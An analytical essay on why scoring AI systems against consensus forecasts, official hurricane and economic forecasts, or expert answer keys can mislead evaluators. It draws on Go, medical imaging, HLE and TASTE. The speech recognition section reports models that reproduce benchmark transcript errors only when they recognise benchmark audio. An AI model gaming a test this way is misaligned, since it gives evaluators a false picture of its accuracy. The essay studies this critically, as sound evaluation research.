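Later studies of people also found a strong relationship between proxy scores and accuracy. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) randomly split each of 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters' questions into two halves. Proxy scores on one half had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on the other, compared with 0.74 for outcome scores. Among the measures tested that don't need outcomes, proxy scores had the highest correlation with accuracy. Intelligence tests, for example, had a correlation of only 0.27.

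Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, found a correlation of 0.66 among 175 people who forecast the same events in five rounds. They used a close relative of proxy scoring, the Brier score each person would get on average if the crowd's probabilities were correct. It was better at identifying poor forecasters than at distinguishing among strong ones, and the researchers concluded that its main benefit was to filter out people who make large errors.

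Scoring against a consensus, like scoring against an imperfect answer key, ranks people or systems most reliably when they differ widely in accuracy, but leading AI systems are often close in accuracy.

Atanasov and Himmelstein note that forecasters in the Good Judgment Project received feedback based on outcomes, so they had no particular reason to aim for the crowd's answer. The results show that closeness to the crowd can identify good forecasters when people are trying to be accurate, but not what would happen if they were trying to match the crowd.

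### Reciprocal scoring

In *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger and colleagues used to compare COVID-19 policies, forecasters know they are scored on how closely they match another skilled group's forecast. If a forecaster expects that group to be competent and to try hard, their best guess about the group's forecast should be their own best guess about the truth.

In the paper's model, a forecaster who reports f loses α(f − truth)² because they care about being right, and π(f − others' average)² because of the prize. Their best report is a weighted average of their estimate of the truth, with weight α/(α + π), and their estimate of the others' average, with weight π/(α + π). If everyone has unbiased evidence, the two estimates are equal, so the forecaster reports honestly.

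In the model, if the forecaster expects the others to be wrong by b, the best report shifts by b × π/(α + π). A forecaster who weights truth and the prize equally moves halfway towards the expected mistake, and one who cares only about the prize moves all the way, as in proxy scoring.

In the first study, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities more than three weeks ahead, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. In the first group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes won $100 each. In the second, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, a control group, prizes depended on a lottery.

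The table gives each group's median error on a standardized scale (lower is better). The main measure uses only people's central estimates, and the other uses the full range of values they gave.

| Group | Central estimates | Whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for closeness to outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
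| Superforecaster panel (17 people) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the two rewarded groups did not differ significantly, and both clearly beat the control group. Across the whole range, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group rewarded on outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that scoring people against a hidden, skilled reference can motivate them about as well as scoring them against outcomes. But the participants had little choice but to aim for the truth. The instructions told them that being accurate was the best way to win, and they apparently couldn't predict the panel's answers. For new cases in India, the reciprocal group's median forecast was about 122,000, while the panel's was about 75,000. The study also didn't test whether closeness to the panel identifies the most accurate individuals, which an evaluator of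 AI systems would want to know.

### Could forecasters agree on a wrong answer?

In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without effort, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or get 500 million from serious modelling. The researchers acknowledge that forecasters could settle on any of these answers. If Anna and Bob both say zero, Charlie loses the prize by saying anything else. Economists call a stable pattern like this an *equilibrium*, and the organizers want only one of the three.

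The researchers respond by assuming that Anna always does the modelling, that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does, and that everyone who does the modelling expects the others who do it to get the same answer. The only equilibrium is then 500 million, because any other number is certain to differ from Anna's. To get closer to this in practice, they suggest recruiting people who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and keeping team membership anonymous so that friends can't collude.

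In this argument, one honest person is enough because a single mismatch means nobody wins the prize. The COVID-19 tournament instead paid people according to their distance from the other team's median, and one person like Anna barely changes the median of a team of twelve. If her eleven teammates all say zero, zero is still the best answer for the other team. The reply therefore works only if most of the forecasters are like Anna. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* warns that if a tournament has many poor forecasters, the good ones will predict poor answers, and everyone will converge on those.

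The assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same answer also leaves out the possibility that careful people share a mistake.

### Questions that nobody can resolve

The second study was the tournament on COVID-19 policies. Karger and colleagues asked what would happen if the government introduced each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Without those conditions, an honest forecaster might predict more deaths with a mask mandate even if mandates save lives, because governments are more likely to mandate masks when a pandemic is bad.

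In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many lives different COVID-19 policies would save that year. The teams didn't communicate, but their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000.

Nobody could check these policy estimates directly, but the forecasters also predicted total deaths assuming no sudden change in policy. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the US reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and the median forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the US had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. These misses don't prove that the policy estimates were wrong, but they show that excellent forecasters can be badly wrong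 as a group.

### What the reference has to be like

Both methods need an unbiased reference that the system can't see, and whose errors the system neither shares nor predicts.

Even excellent forecasters can produce a biased reference. In a large tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Subject experts gave higher probabilities but also underestimated progress.

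If superforecasters had been the reference, a system that expected faster AI progress would have scored worse, despite being more accurate, than one that copied their forecasts. The three misses may well reflect a single misjudgment about the speed of AI progress. If so, adding more questions about AI would not have helped.

Keeping the reference hidden is easier. An evaluator can prevent copying by collecting the system's answers before the crowd or panel gives its own. But a forecaster may still predict a reference they can't see. After the COVID-19 tournament, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey, and seven admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, with an average difference of about 15%. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's "even if it was objectively inaccurate".

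Forecasters can also share errors unintentionally. When Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten looked into COVID-19 policies, he relied on what seemed to be the best paper, and he points out that the forecasters could have done the same. If two teams rely on the same wrong paper, they make the same mistake and both get good scores. An evaluator can do little to prevent this, because it depends on what the system and the people who produced the reference have learned from.

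Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They would trust scores based on agreement only where those scores have shown some statistical value, such as helping to predict measurable outcomes. They propose pairing questions about real events with questions about the other team's forecasts, to learn how closely accuracy on one is related to accuracy on the other. An evaluator would still have to assume that the same relationship holds for questions that never resolve.

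## What is lost when the target is an official forecast instead of the event?

Hurricane forecasts are a good case for measuring this loss. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast for every Atlantic and eastern Pacific storm and later publishes the forecast's errors, and an AI model has recently started to produce more accurate forecasts than the center's.

### How the center makes and scores its forecasts

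Every six hours during a storm, a forecaster at the center predicts its position and maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. The forecast comes out three hours after the observations it starts from (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). The big physics-based models take longer than that to run, so the forecaster shifts each model's previous run to fit the storm's current position. Several *consensus aids* combine the models. One of the best, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and tries to correct its biases.

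The forecaster then applies judgment and prefers to change the forecast gradually. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid a forecast that jumps around.

After the season, the center compares each forecast with the *best track*, its reconstruction of where the storm went and how strong it was. The track error is the distance between the predicted and best-track positions at the same time. The intensity error is the absolute difference between the predicted and best-track wind speeds.

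The best track is itself an estimate, but it is a sound outcome to score track forecasts against. Analysts deliberately smooth out short wobbles, so the best track can be 5 to 10 miles from a hurricane's known position at a given moment. That matters a little for 12-hour forecasts, which miss by about 20 nautical miles on average, and hardly at all for three-day forecasts. (A nautical mile is 1.85 km.) The UK's Met Office, in *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*, scores its model against positions reported in real time, and notes that switching to best tracks usually makes only a minor difference to a season's averages.

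### AI models against the official forecast

The center first used AI models in its operations in 2025. The table gives that season's average track errors in nautical miles, from Cangialosi and colleagues' report. Within each ocean, both columns cover the same forecasts.

| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
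| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Google DeepMind's model had 18% less error than the official forecast at three days in the Atlantic and 27% less at four days in the eastern Pacific. The five-day figures cover only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, so a few storms could have changed them substantially. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones, because the model wasn't available yet.

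For intensity, the official forecast was more accurate than DeepMind's model at every lead time in the eastern Pacific, and the two were close in the Atlantic.

Like DeepMind's, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had lower track errors than the official forecast in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), though its intensity forecasts showed essentially no skill.

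DeepMind's track forecasts kept their lead in 2026. By 6 September, their errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days, Local 10 reported, using figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), Lowry found DeepMind still ahead in both oceans in mid-October. These figures are preliminary, and they probably depend heavily on the Pacific because the Atlantic had few storms. The Atlantic had only 10 named storms and one hurricane all season, while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes, according to WSB Radio's *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014* (2026).

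Conventional models initially predicted that the Atlantic hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted landfall in the Florida Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). But the official forecast was 20% to 40% more accurate on the storm's strength. Michael Brennan, the National Hurricane Center's director, also said that DeepMind's model had done poorly on the track of a Pacific hurricane, Simon, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026).

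### How an agreement score would have ranked them

An evaluator could have scored models on the three-day Atlantic forecasts from 2025 by their average distance from the officially forecast position. A copy of the official forecast would then have scored 0, and a model that got every position exactly right would have scored 81.4 nautical miles, the official forecast's average error.

DeepMind's exact score can't be calculated from the published averages, but its average distance from the official forecast must have been between 81.4 − 66.5 = 14.9 and 81.4 + 66.5 = 147.9 nautical miles. A copy of the official forecast would have a distance of zero, so it was certain to beat DeepMind's model on this measure even though its errors in predicting the event were 22% larger.

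DeepMind's model would probably have lost to HCCA as well if both had been scored by agreement with the official forecast. HCCA's average error was 87.4 nautical miles, nearly a third larger than DeepMind's, but forecasters consult HCCA when they write the official forecast, so HCCA tends to be close to it.

Official caution about intensity could have caused a similar problem. The center used to raise its predicted peak in steps as a storm strengthened, so its forecasts often lagged behind the storm, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. A model that predicted the full strength immediately would have scored badly until the official forecast caught up. The center has since become bolder. In 2025, largely because of DeepMind's model, it predicted that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5, the top of the scale, when the storm's winds were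 only 80 mph.

The official forecast now partly follows the AI. KSL reports that forecasters shaped their predictions for Isaias to match DeepMind's closely. In 2026 the National Hurricane Center also added the model to some of its consensus aids, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Forecasters still departed from the model on 7 October, when the official track lay west of DeepMind's even after a shift to the east, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026).

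This makes agreement with the official forecast even harder to interpret. As forecasters came to trust DeepMind's model, its agreement score would have improved even if the model had stayed the same. A rival model would lose marks for differing from DeepMind's. If forecasters adopt a serious mistake from DeepMind's model, an agreement score will hide it.

### When the "observed" weather comes from a model

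Best tracks exist only for tropical storms. To score a forecast of temperature or wind over the whole globe, evaluators need a value for every point on a grid, including stretches of ocean and layers of the upper air that have hardly any instruments. Forecasting centres fill the gaps by combining the available observations with a short forecast from their own physics-based model. They call the result an *analysis*. A *reanalysis* repeats the process for past decades.

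Researchers often treat reanalysis datasets as the observed weather, and most AI weather models learn from them. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* describes AI models as trained on reanalysis output from physics-based models to minimize errors in that training data. This should do little harm where observations are plentiful, but where they are sparse, the reanalysis depends more on the physics-based model, including its biases.

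An AI model trained on a reanalysis tends to share its biases, and scoring the model against the same reanalysis doesn't penalize those biases. This scoring therefore favours AI models trained on that reanalysis and physics-based models similar to the one that produced it.

Scoring forecasts against a reanalysis may hide errors in hurricane winds. A global grid with boxes tens of kilometres wide smooths out the narrow ring of extreme wind around a hurricane's eye, so storms in a reanalysis tend to be too weak. The European Centre's AI model greatly underestimates storm intensity. Brennan says that earlier AI models predicted track well but intensity badly, and that their training data weren't specific to hurricanes. Those forecasts could have looked accurate against a reanalysis with the same weak storms, but the problem was obvious when they were compared with best tracks. The European Centre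 introduced a correction in August 2026. Local 10 reports that it cut the intensity error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms.

Google DeepMind instead trained its model on global atmospheric data and expert-reviewed records of nearly 5,000 past storms, according to its *WeatherNext* (2026). The model predicts intensity well, although its input grid is also coarse, at 28 km. DeepMind says it doesn't fully understand why such a coarse grid is enough. The storm records seem likely to be part of the reason, since they give the model wind speeds that a global grid blurs.

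An evaluator can avoid much of this bias by scoring forecasts against measurements from weather stations, balloons and buoys. But these instruments are mostly where people live, so the scores are less informative about the places where a reanalysis is least reliable.

### Errors that persist for years

Some errors in official forecasts are stable enough for a system to learn. The center's five-day forecasts of wind speed in the eastern Pacific were too low by an average of 5.6 knots from 2020 to 2024 and 5.7 knots in 2025. A system trained to match those forecasts would learn to predict winds nearly 6 knots too low, and would get a better agreement score than an unbiased system with otherwise identical errors.

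The center's estimates of the chance that a storm will form within seven days have a similar problem. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the estimates for 2023–25 were too low across most of the probability range in both oceans.

Other biases are specific to a single season. In 2025, the official five-day forecasts for the Atlantic placed storms an average of 120 nautical miles too far to the east-northeast, compared with a bias of 11 nautical miles over the previous five years. A developer who tuned a model to match the 2025 forecasts would have taught it an error that might never recur.

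Economic forecasts can err in the same direction for much longer. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts behind the government's budgets, has for most of its existence since 2010 expected productivity growth to recover towards its pace before the 2008 financial crisis, but that recovery mostly hasn't happened. A system trained to match those forecasts would have learned the same optimism.

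In March 2025 the OBR forecast that productivity would grow by about 1.3% a year in the medium term, and in November it cut this to 1.0%. A system that said 1.0% in March would have had a squared distance of 0.09 from the official forecast, while a system that copied the forecast would have had a distance of zero. By November the 1.0% answer would have matched the official forecast, although nobody yet knew how productivity would turn out. Scoring against an average of private forecasts may not solve this, because private forecasters sometimes follow official ones.

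### Language models and surveys of economists

Each quarter, economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters forecast growth, inflation, unemployment and other quantities. Researchers have compared language models with surveys like this in two quite different ways.

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) measures how closely a language model's forecasts match the survey of economists. The researchers had Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, forecast economic quantities from *Wall Street Journal* articles, then correlated its average answers with the economists' forecasts for 13 quantities. The survey was a sensible comparison because they wanted to study how a language model forms its expectations and to check that their model behaved like one in earlier work. For a researcher who wants to know what economists expect, the economists' answers are also the right outcome to predict.

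The same correlation would be poor evidence that the model can forecast the economy. If economists predict inflation of 2%, 3% and 4% in three successive years and a model predicts 4%, 5% and 6%, the correlation is perfect even though the model's forecast is two points higher than theirs every year.

*Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) tested whether a language model could combine economists' forecasts from a European Central Bank survey better than a simple average does. The researchers gave the model the individual forecasts and told it to weight them by past accuracy and allow for delays in how economists respond to news. The model's combined forecasts beat the simple average on several indicators, particularly a year ahead.

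Scoring the model by agreement with the simple average would have penalized every change it made. The result needs some caution, because the model may have seen the economic data for those years in training.

### The case for official forecasts as targets

Officials can reasonably argue that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters in a forecast. During Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than the official forecast, but its early predictions jumped around while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Someone deciding whether to evacuate an island may be better off with a slightly less accurate forecast that doesn't reverse every six hours.

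That is a good reason to reward steadiness, but an evaluator can measure it directly. Cangialosi and colleagues plot each model's error and how much its predictions change from one forecast to the next. By this measure, official forecasts in 2023–25 were steadier than HCCA and several leading physics-based models. An agreement score would reward a model for matching both the official forecast's steadiness and its mistakes, without separating the two. Official forecasts may not always be steadier, since Brennan said that the AI models were the more consistent ones during Isaias.

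Official forecasters are also more publicly accountable than most AI developers. The center has public targets under a 1993 federal law. In 2025 its goal for two-day Atlantic track errors was 52 nautical miles, and it narrowly missed with 53.4. It missed its intensity goal of 10 knots by more, with 13.7. This record gives the public good reason to trust the center, because it compares the center's forecasts with what storms actually did. A developer who reports only agreement with the official forecast hasn't reported that comparison for its own system.

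Official forecasts are most useful as a minimum standard for identifying weak systems. Of the 12 models and consensus aids that the center compared with its three-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025, 11 had larger average errors than the official forecast. HWRF, an older physics-based hurricane model, had an average error of 311 nautical miles at five days, so its forecasts must have been at least 143 nautical miles from the official ones on average. An evaluator who had to choose quickly could reasonably have treated a gap that large as a warning sign.

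The twelfth was DeepMind's model, so a rule that rejected anything far from the official forecast could also have rejected the best system. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett still advised the public to focus on the official forecast because it surpasses any individual model. That was good advice for years, but the center's 2025 track figures contain an exception. Evaluators can find such exceptions quickly for hurricanes, since the center had the data for its full 2025 comparison by the following February.

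## What happens when an expert panel's verdict is the answer key?

Hurricane forecasters find out within days where a storm went, but a panel of radiologists or peer reviewers may never learn whether it was right. In a few cases, researchers have also scored AI systems on something the experts didn't decide, and the results can look very different.

### Playing Go like a professional

The board game Go allows an unusually clean comparison because the rules decide who wins. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained two neural networks with the same design. One learned to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

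A network trained on human Go games correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training, and after three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. An evaluator who used the professionals' moves as the answer key would have picked the weaker network.

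Agreement with professionals did track AlphaGo Zero's progress early in training. It rose steeply as the program went from random to competent play, then levelled off at around half while the program kept getting stronger. Professionals' mistakes don't explain all of the remaining disagreement, since a Go position often has several good moves and the answer key contains only one.

### Patients' pain and survival

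Doctors grade arthritis on knee X-rays from 0 to 4 using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported, instead of the grade a radiologist gave. In patients the network hadn't seen, its predictions explained about 16% of the variation in pain, while the radiologists' grades explained about 10%.

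Black patients in the study reported more pain than other patients. The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of that difference, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%, so the X-rays apparently contained signs of painful damage that the scale leaves out. If the researchers had scored the network by agreement with the grades, using those signs would have lowered its score.

The radiologists may still have applied the scale well. It describes visible changes to the joint, which a surgeon may want to know about whether or not the patient is in pain. But using the grade as the answer key for a question about pain would be a mistake.

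Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope, and the grade is supposed to indicate how dangerous the cancer is. *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2021) checked this against patient deaths. It used the C-index, which is roughly how often the patient with the worse grade dies of the cancer sooner. Guessing gives 0.5. For 1,517 patients whose original pathology reports included a grade, the AI's grades scored 0.85 and the pathologists' scored 0.79.

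The AI had learned to recognise tissue patterns from pathologists' annotations, so a system can learn from experts and still grade better than they do, as in the simulations by Richie and colleagues. But the evidence is fairly limited, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.00 to 0.14 and all the patients came from one European centre. Survival is also an imperfect test of the grades, because doctors presumably treated patients with worse grades more aggressively. If the treatment worked, it would have made the pathologists' grades look less accurate than they were.

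### How panels settle their disagreements

When no outcome is available to label a benchmark's cases, its creators can take a majority vote of the experts or have them *adjudicate*, which means discussing the cases they disagree on. *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models* (Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues, 2020) describes one version of adjudication. Three radiologists read each X-ray separately. If they disagreed, they looked again with access to each other's labels and comments, for several rounds if necessary. On one test set, the share of X-rays with full agreement rose from just over 41% to just under 97%.

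Adjudication can also find disease that a vote misses. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) had three retina specialists discuss photographs of diabetic patients' eyes until they agreed. A majority vote of three general ophthalmologists caught 83.8% of the cases that the specialists labelled as moderate or worse disease.

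When a vote differed from the adjudicated label, the most common reason was missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels. Discussion should fix this kind of mistake, because once one person points out a bulge the others can see it. Discussion is less likely to fix a mistaken belief that the whole panel shares. If all three experts make the same mistake on their first reading, they have no disagreement to discuss and the mistake goes into the answer key. A rise in agreement from 41% to 97% also doesn't show how many of the new labels are correct, since people sometimes give way to a confident colleague.

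### Speech recognition models that copy transcription errors

The clearest measurement of AI systems reproducing an answer key's mistakes comes from speech recognition. Developers usually compare models by *word error rate*, the number of word errors divided by the number of words in a human-approved transcript. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, August 2026) examines VoxPopuli, a popular benchmark of European Parliament speeches whose transcripts contain many mistakes. For example, the transcripts systematically leave out the opening "thank you, Mr President", even though it's audible in the recording.

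To find the mistakes, the researchers ran four accurate models and flagged every place where all four contradicted the transcript in the same way. This gave 1,113 errors, affecting about 3% of the words and 40% of the clips. People who had corrected some of the transcripts by hand had made 93% of the same corrections. Using a consensus of models to correct a human key may still be risky. When 18 language models graded students' programs in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025), they agreed closely with the models' consensus but only moderately with the teachers.

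Lebryk and colleagues tested 11 open models. The six with the best word error rates, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors in the reference transcripts. Every model with a word error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced 10% or fewer. If about 3% of the reference words are wrong, a model that reproduces 30% of those errors instead of 10% lowers its word error rate by roughly 0.6 percentage points without transcribing better. That is a large part of the gap between the two groups.

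The models could often identify the right words. When the researchers cut a recording down to a short window around an error, several models stopped reproducing the error. Many also reproduced fewer errors when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences. Adding eight seconds of real benchmark audio to the synthetic clips brought some of the errors back. The models had apparently learned to recognise audio from the benchmark and to reproduce its errors only when that audio was present.

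It is unclear how the models learned to reproduce errors in the benchmark's transcripts. The training data in the public version of the dataset includes 40% of the test speakers, but models reproduced errors about as often for the other speakers. They may have memorised leaked transcripts, or developers may have repeatedly kept whichever version scored best. A perfect transcriber would have a word error rate of about 3% on this benchmark, so any model with a lower rate must be reproducing errors, as Lebryk and colleagues point out.

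High scores in medicine may deserve the same suspicion. Based on how often experts agree, researchers had conjectured that accuracy on a dataset of brain-wave recordings couldn't go much above 90%. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2024) then reported 99.0%. The labels may have had fewer errors than people thought, but the score alone can't rule out that the model learned the labellers' habits.

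### Wrong answers in an expert-written exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists. FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature and estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take about 4 points (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, 2025). The exam's organisers put the figure at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health after their own review.

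One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each of which lasted a fraction of a second, and they expect it to be a solid rather than a gas.

The organisers probably made the problem worse by accepting only questions that leading AI models got wrong. If a specialist supplied a wrong answer and the models gave the right one, the models were marked wrong and the question passed the filter. Reviewers also didn't have to check an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

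On these estimates, a system that answered every question correctly would score only 71% to 82% on the affected subjects. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which later tried to correct the whole exam, found that models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the corrections. These errors are less likely to help a weak system than those in the speech transcripts, because the system would have to give the same strange answer as the specialist. They mostly hide improvement among strong systems, unless a system has been exposed to the answer key.

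### Judging criticisms instead of matching verdicts

Researchers often test AI reviewers of scientific papers by whether their scores are similar to human reviewers' scores or whether they predict which papers get accepted. This is a weak test because human verdicts vary so much. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

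In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms that AI and human reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%.

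Scoring AI reviewers by how often they matched a human reviewer's criticisms would have given a different impression. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, and another human raised 25.8%, so the AI would have seemed about as good as one more human reviewer. Roughly a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched no human reviewer's, and this score would have given them no credit, whether or not they were correct.

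The scientists' ratings are still expert opinions. But a scientist who reads a criticism can check it against the paper and accept a point they hadn't thought of, whereas under a fixed answer key, anything its writers missed earns no credit. Having scientists rate the criticisms seems to me the most practical improvement available when there is no outcome to score against.

The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average. A reviewer who must choose five points can leave out the weak ones. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans. Their criticisms overlapped with each other much more than the humans' did (21% against 3%), so a panel of AI reviewers would add less variety than its size suggests.

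### TASTE: choosing between safety proposals

A judgment about which research projects are worth doing is harder to check than a criticism of a finished paper. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and argue that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth for tasks this hard to verify.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. If a researcher was strongly confident about two proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart, the two could enter the benchmark with that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

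The final benchmark has 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answer on 60% of them, and the other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the preferred answer 77% of the time. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the other new models scored near chance.

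Although a panel produced the benchmark, each answer is one person's opinion. According to Baig and colleagues, one researcher supplied about 40% of the answers, and the top three supplied 79 of the 92. After discussion, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose from 59% to 68% for strongly confident preferences, but across all preferences it went from 53% to 49%, no better than chance.

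The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers also depends heavily on which pairs are included:

| Pairs | Other researchers' agreement | Fable 5's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 | 77% | 60% |
| 74 pairs written for different questions | 76% | 69% with the questions shown, 61% with them hidden |
| 18 pairs written for the same question | 82% | 31% with the question shown, 47% with it hidden |
| 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals | about 70% | 62% |

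With only 92 pairs, luck matters a lot. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%. This comparison is rough because the models' choices aren't independent and many pairs share a proposal. Fable 5 probably isn't just guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer. But differences of a few points between models mean very little, and a new model would have to score below about 40% before bad luck became an unlikely explanation.

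### Poor judgment or justified dissent?

A model could score badly on TASTE because it can't recognise good research, or because it recognises good research that these ten people undervalue. The published results allow some tests of both explanations.

Suppose Fable 5 were right about every pair, so the answer key was wrong on the 40% where they differ. If the other researchers were also right only 60% of the time, and their errors were independent of the key's, they would match the key on just 52% of pairs. To match it on 77%, they would have to share about 70% of its errors. That could happen in a small field where people read the same papers, especially as all ten researchers came from two organisations, but it's a strong claim and would need separate evidence.

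If the errors are independent and the researchers are all equally accurate, agreement of 77% implies that the key is right on about 87% of pairs. A model that matches the key 60% of the time would then be right on about 64%. Under these assumptions, mistakes in the key explain little of Fable 5's low score.

The meaning of a low score also depends on the instructions. For the main results, Baig and colleagues told each model to predict a particular researcher's preference, "not your own". A model should then give the researcher's answer even if it disagrees, so justified disagreement is a weak explanation for a low score. It is a better explanation in a second version, where they asked for the model's own judgment. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when predicting the researcher and 62% when giving its own opinion, while Grok 4.5 went from 58% to 50%. With 92 pairs, either change could be noise.

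Some of the disagreement looks like plain error. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by an average of up to 25 percentage points, and a preference shouldn't depend on which proposal came first. Opus 5's probabilities moved by only about 7 points, so its opinions were fairly stable, but they were almost unrelated to the researchers' and could still reflect bad judgment of another kind.

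Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question it was written for. The models got the same instructions as the researchers, which stated that every proposal answered its question well enough and that this shouldn't affect the score. On the 18 pairs written for the same question, Opus 5 matched the key 22% of the time with the question shown and 39% with it hidden. This bias can push a model below chance even without a deeper disagreement about research. Hiding the question would be an easy way to check whether the bias explains the low scores in the November rerun.

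If a model's disagreements with the key were justified, the model might agree with the other researchers when they reject the key. Most of those researchers rejected the key's answer on 16 pairs, and Fable 5 still chose that answer on nine of them. That's no sign that its disagreements are justified, but 16 pairs are far too few to settle the question.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more practical or more novel. The models' overall choices closely followed their answers on importance, which had little to do with the key. Their answers on novelty matched the key moderately well but had little effect on their overall choices.

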